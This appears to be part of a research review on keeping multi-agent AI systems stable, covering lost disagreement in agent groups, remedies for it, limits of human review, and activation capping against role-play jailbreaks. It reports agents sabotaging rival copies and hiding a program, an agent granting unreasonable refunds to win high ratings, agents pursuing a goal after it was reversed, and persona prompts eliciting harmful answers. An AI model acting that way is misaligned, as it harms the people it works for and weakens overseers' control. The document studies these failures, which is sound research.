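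Reviewers who discuss a case with each other can lose the disagreement that made them useful. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision where the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and facts that only individual members knew favoured the right one. For most models, the groups chose correctly in 17% to 36% of 400 trials, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. A lone reviewer that has noticed a problem could be outvoted in the same way.

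### Three attempts to keep opinions apart

Fadel and colleagues tested three remedies for the loss of variety in their groups of 25 agents. In the first, Private Anchor, each agent wrote a public answer and a private one that no other agent saw. The researchers prompted each agent to give its own view a weight of between 75% and 95%.

Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate (OBMRD) removed names and near-duplicate arguments, and restored recent arguments from a side that had nearly vanished. Each agent answered twice, with the two sides' arguments in opposite orders. Its recorded position changed only if both answers moved in the same direction, and then only by the smaller of the two shifts. Agents whose position had stopped changing also had to consider an argument for the opposite side.

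The last remedy, Role-Grounding Reasoning, required an agent to base its reasoning on an observation from its own role, such as nurse or shop owner. The agent could not give other agents' agreement as a reason.

| Condition | Runs that kept more variance than without a remedy | Average final variance | Average round when variance had halved | Runs classed as ending on one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
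| No remedy | – | 0.113 | 2.84 | 53 of 108 |
| Private Anchor, public answers | 65 of 108 | 0.179 | 3.88 | 46 of 108 |
| OBMRD | 84 of 108 | 0.226 | 3.95 | 5 of 108 |
| Role-Grounding Reasoning | 74 of 108 | 0.187 | 3.64 | 47 of 108 |

All three remedies mostly delayed the loss of variety by about one round. The average times for variance to halve exclude runs in which it never did, so they somewhat understate the benefit, but variance halved in at least 84 of the 108 runs under each remedy. Under Private Anchor, the agents' private answers lost variety as early as answers in the baseline did, so their private opinions were no better protected than their public ones.

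OBMRD had the largest effect. Agents working alone ended with a variance of 0.324. Against that baseline, OBMRD preserved a little over half of the variety that discussion would otherwise have removed, and it nearly eliminated one-sided endings. Part of this follows from its design, because an agent that may change its position only when two answers agree will change it less. The same rule could make an agent slower to accept a good correction. The program that scored the results also helped decide when agents could change position, so the measurement wasn't independent of the method being tested.

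These remedies can slow agreement, but they don't show whether it is justified, because they add no new information about the world. A simpler precaution is to collect each agent's judgement before it reads the others', since groups lost most of their variety by the second round. Fadel and colleagues recommend treating anything agents say later as arguments rather than votes.

Peer agents sometimes correct each other's behaviour, but they can also provoke bad behaviour in the first place. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same software in three different languages, without telling them about each other, and watched for four hours. Copies of every model tested began to sabotage their rivals. In 98% of the 120 runs with Mythos 5, they eventually agreed a truce, while most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. After one conflict, an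 Opus 4.8 agent admitted that it had "behaved badly" by hiding a program from the others.

### Does human contact stabilize an agent?

In many of the truces, the agents asked for a person to intervene. Only a person could tell them which language the operator wanted. The main advantage of human correction is that it can settle what the goal is, as well as whether the agent is meeting it.

The main limit on human feedback is reviewers' attention. The agents in the five *Emergence World* towns took 70,489 actions over about 15 days. At 30 seconds per action, reviewing them all would take 587 hours, so supervising 50 agents would require about five full-time reviewers working every day. In practice, a person would see a small sample and would probably miss changes that appear only across many actions.

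People can also reinforce the behaviour they should be correcting. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes messages like "This code is wrong" from ones like "You understand me so well". Both are feedback, but the second may strengthen a misunderstanding. In the paper's example, a user who depends on a job refuses to write a report. The model treats the refusal and the user's continued replies as signs that the user wants to finish the report first and rest afterwards. Like the scores in *BioBlue*, the refusal is in the model's context but doesn't have the intended corrective effect.

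In experiments, feedback has also made behaviour less stable, so what a person says seems to matter more than whether a person is present. One of Shao and colleagues' agents learned from high customer ratings to grant unreasonable refunds, and rejecting Claude Sonnet 4.5's work without explanation shifted its political answers. Some of the simulated users in Lu and colleagues' experiments moved models away from their assistant persona, while others kept them close to it.

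How a correction is delivered may matter too. When Menon and colleagues reversed an agent's goal mid-run, they edited the original system prompt without sending a message to announce the change. Such a message might have worked better on the models that kept pursuing the old goal, so the test is weak evidence that agents resist announced corrections.

No published experiment seems to vary human feedback directly over a long autonomous run. The difference in speed between Anthropic's two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't show the effect of human direction. A researcher directed the first, which took 11 days, and nobody directed the second, but the second team also had a newer model, far more agents and 47 proved lemmas from the first attempt.

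To test which kinds of feedback keep behaviour stable, researchers could give copies of one agent the same work for a week. One group would receive no messages, another neutral messages, a third specific corrections and a fourth praise regardless of performance. Halfway through, the researchers would stop all messages to see whether any effect lasted. They would also need to test choices that the corrections had never mentioned, because an agent that had only learned to avoid one criticized action could look as though its values were stable.

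### Holding the persona in place from inside

Lu and colleagues also tested an intervention that needs no feedback on conduct. Activation capping changes the model's internal activations whenever they fall too far from the assistant persona. With h for the activations, v for the Assistant Axis and τ for the lowest permitted position on that axis, the rule is

new h = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 10. If the current position h · v is 7, the rule adds 3v to h, which brings the position up to 10. If the position is 12, the rule changes nothing. Lu and colleagues applied the rule at every word fragment, in 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80. They set τ at the 25th percentile of positions recorded while the models answered questions as themselves and as other characters.

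They then gave the models 1,100 harmful requests, each with a prompt assigning the model a character likely to comply. Without capping, these prompts succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. A 60% reduction from the original rates would still leave harmful responses to roughly 26% to 35% of requests. The researchers chose the capping settings that did best on these same tests, so the results on new requests might be somewhat worse.

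The model can't overlook capping as it can a reminder. But capping requires access to the model's internals, and nobody seems to have tested it on an agent running for days. It also stabilizes only the persona. An agent managing a fund may buy wind farms against its instructions while still sounding like a helpful assistant, and capping would probably not change those trades.
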